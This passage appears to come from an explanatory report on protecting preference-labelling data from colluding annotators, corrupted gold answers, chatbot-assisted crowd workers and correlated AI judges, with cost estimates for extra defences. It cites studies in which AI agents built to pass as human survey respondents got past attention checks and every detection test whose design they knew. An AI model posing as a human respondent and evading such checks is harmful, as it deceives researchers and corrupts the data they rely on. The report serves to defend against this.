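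Voting is the first defence that checks the annotator's labels on heaters, and it overturns nearly all of the false ones. An audit that compares annotators subject by subject would then expose him.

Gold checks and trust gating both miss an attacker who labels 98% of the job honestly, because they rely on his overall record. Voting and a subject-by-subject audit add protection because they can catch his lies without relying on that record.

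### False gold answers spread to the other defences

A corrupted gold set is more dangerous, because each defence can pass the gold set's errors on to the next. Suppose each annotator answers 25 gold items, three of which are heater questions with false recorded answers, and 30 of the 100 annotators are accomplices who always give the false answer about heaters. The developer keeps all the annotators but gives more voting weight to those who score well on the gold items, using the logarithmic weights described earlier.

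1. Honest annotators match about 80% of the gold answers on file, and accomplices match 91%.
2. The trust scores turn these results into average voting weights of 1.4 for honest annotators and 2.3 for accomplices.
3. Two accomplices can now outvote three honest annotators, by 4.7 to 4.2. If everyone had the average weight for their group, about 98 of the 200 heater comparisons would be wrong, compared with 53 if all votes counted equally.
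4. An auditor compares each annotator with the final labels. On ten heater comparisons, honest annotators disagree with about 3.8 of the labels and accomplices with about 2.3. With equal votes, the figures would have been 1.8 and 5.3.

The audit would therefore make the honest annotators look suspicious. AATMF recommends looking for annotators whose labels differ systematically from the combined result. That is good advice when the combined result is mostly right, but here it would lead the developer to dismiss honest annotators. If she also dismissed everyone who matched fewer than 20 gold answers, the accomplices' share of the accounts would rise from 30% to 38%.

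Colluders can get a weaker version of this advantage without an insider. If they work out which items are gold, as Checco and colleagues showed is possible, they can label those items correctly to protect their trust scores and mislabel others.

An outside expert who relabelled a random 500 of the final labels could stop one failure from leading to the next, since about 100 false labels would probably be enough to show that something was wrong. But if she had also written the false gold answers, she could approve the false labels.

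### Annotators who use chatbots

Honest annotators can also make the same mistakes if they get their answers from the same chatbot. According to Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise texts. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use the models and making copying harder cut the share by about half.

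More recent rates of suspected language model use vary widely between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. They based this on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions, so some suspicions may be wrong. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so a trust gate based on past approval would have let them all in. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

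Studies that look for fully automated AI agents tend to find fewer cases than studies that look for people who paste in answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study by Gordon and colleagues that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% from Mechanical Turk. Outsiders can't check the detection tool, because Prolific hasn't released it. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests for AI ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a Mechanical Turk panel. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed.

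These figures come from surveys and writing tasks, so they are only a rough guide to preference labelling. An annotator can ask a chatbot which answer is better and click that answer, leaving no pasted text to detect.

Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to stop a capable AI agent. Westwood built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattentive people, so they offer little protection against someone who deliberately adapts to them.

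People who use chatbots carelessly are easier to catch. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected users passed a reading comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. The question was easy for chatbots, so the suspected users may have been using them only for the written answers and clicking through the rest.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue optimistically that an agent that passes one check must still build up a credible account history and avoid the platform's searches for coordinated activity. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal rejected their reply, but the argument is reasonable and consistent with the low rates on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, however, nearly everyone had an excellent record and submitted a suspicious survey, which suggests that account history can be a weak defence.

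### Why chatbots weaken voting

Chatbot users tend to give similar answers. On one open question in Xu and Malkin's survey, the average similarity in meaning was 0.535 among suspected AI answers and 0.347 among the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 14 noticed it partly because different workers gave such similar answers.

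In the invented job, suppose a third of the annotators secretly copy the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, as often as the other annotators. Their gold scores would look normal, but the chatbot would supply at least three of the five votes on about a fifth of the comparisons. After the vote, about 3.4% of all labels would be wrong instead of 0.9%.

If the chatbot's mistakes were concentrated on heaters, the result could look like a targeted attack. A check for collusion might flag annotators who had never met. The developer would correctly conclude that their votes weren't independent, but would blame collusion instead of the chatbot.

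### AI judges

Developers who replace annotators with several AI judges have the same problem in a more measurable form. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and every vote counts in full. If they always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and the whole panel is worth one vote.

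Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A rougher estimate for groups of ten human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

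Replacing a simple majority vote with a more complex method hardly helped. On the main dataset, Dawid-Skene was slightly less accurate than the majority vote, and weighting the judges by their measured accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points.

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choices between two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent votes. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 votes, and adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than a vote of the original three. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of independent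 votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling online shopping data, estimates that its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. The panel still did better than any of its members. Kohli found that the best single judge usually matched or beat the panel, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the judges.

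The main danger for a developer is counting the same evidence several times. If AI judges label the heater comparisons, a trust score based on their agreement rises when they make the same mistakes, and an AI auditor may approve those mistakes. Gold answers from people could expose them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find which judges fail together and to choose a voting rule before applying it to new data. When they tried this on eight other datasets, their method selected an ordinary majority vote every time, so the warning about shared errors may be more useful than changing the voting rule.

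### Combined defences against an informed attacker

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether defences fail together, though they studied surveys rather than labelling. They started with 12 tests for detecting AI agents and kept the five that caught many agents but few people. These included checks on typing patterns and hidden instructions that only an AI would read.

They then asked outside experts to build agents that could evade detection. Six of the agents came from experts who knew nothing about the survey, and the tests caught every one. Another expert knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The finished agent got past all four of the tests it faced every time. (Its designer did not try to evade the fifth, a commercial bot check, because doing so would have broken the terms of use.)

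Each view therefore seems right for a different kind of attacker. The defences were very strong against an agent whose designer didn't know the tests, but four tests were no better than one when the designer knew them.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that many such agents are in use, because their own agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people about eight, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. That should deter people who want the money, but not a well-funded saboteur.

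None of the labelling experiments described so far tested all five defences against an attacker who knew about them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of threats to online studies, reports that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures under adversarial conditions.

### Where to spend the next dollar

The table compares three ways to extend the defences in the invented job, at the prices assumed earlier.

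| Extra protection | Cost | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 gold answers, using 500 different items | $3,750 | Removes nearly everyone who flips half their answers, but a lone heater attacker still passes 93% of the time |
| 20,000 more labels, from three per comparison to five | $10,000 | Cuts honest errors in the final labels from about 280 to 86; with attackers on 10% of the accounts, cuts wrong heater labels from 19 to ten |
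| Outside expert relabels 500 final labels | $2,500 | Gives a 46% chance of recognising an attack that left 50 false labels |

Of these defences, extra labels work best against honest mistakes, but they are an expensive way to protect against colluders. If attackers held 30% of the accounts, going from three labels to five would reduce wrong heater labels only from about 62 to 53. A developer who already has three labels per comparison and has never had an outside audit should probably buy one before buying more labels.

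Extra labels can also cost more than their listed price because some have to be discarded. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several, reports paying crowd workers $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75. If the developer had to discard the same share of her extra labels, she would pay about $22,800 for 20,000 usable ones.

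The developer can get more protection from the same number of labels by using two vendors. If attackers hold 30% of the accounts at one vendor and none at the other, taking three labels from the first and two from the second would leave about 21 wrong heater comparisons instead of 53. The vendors would also disagree unusually often about heaters, so the developer would know where to look. The vendors must use different people for this to work, because two companies that hire the same subcontractor may both supply the same colluders.

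The gold set also needs an author who does not work for either vendor or carry out the audit. The auditor should be equally independent and choose her own sample. Otherwise the developer may pay $2,500 for a check that repeats an existing mistake.
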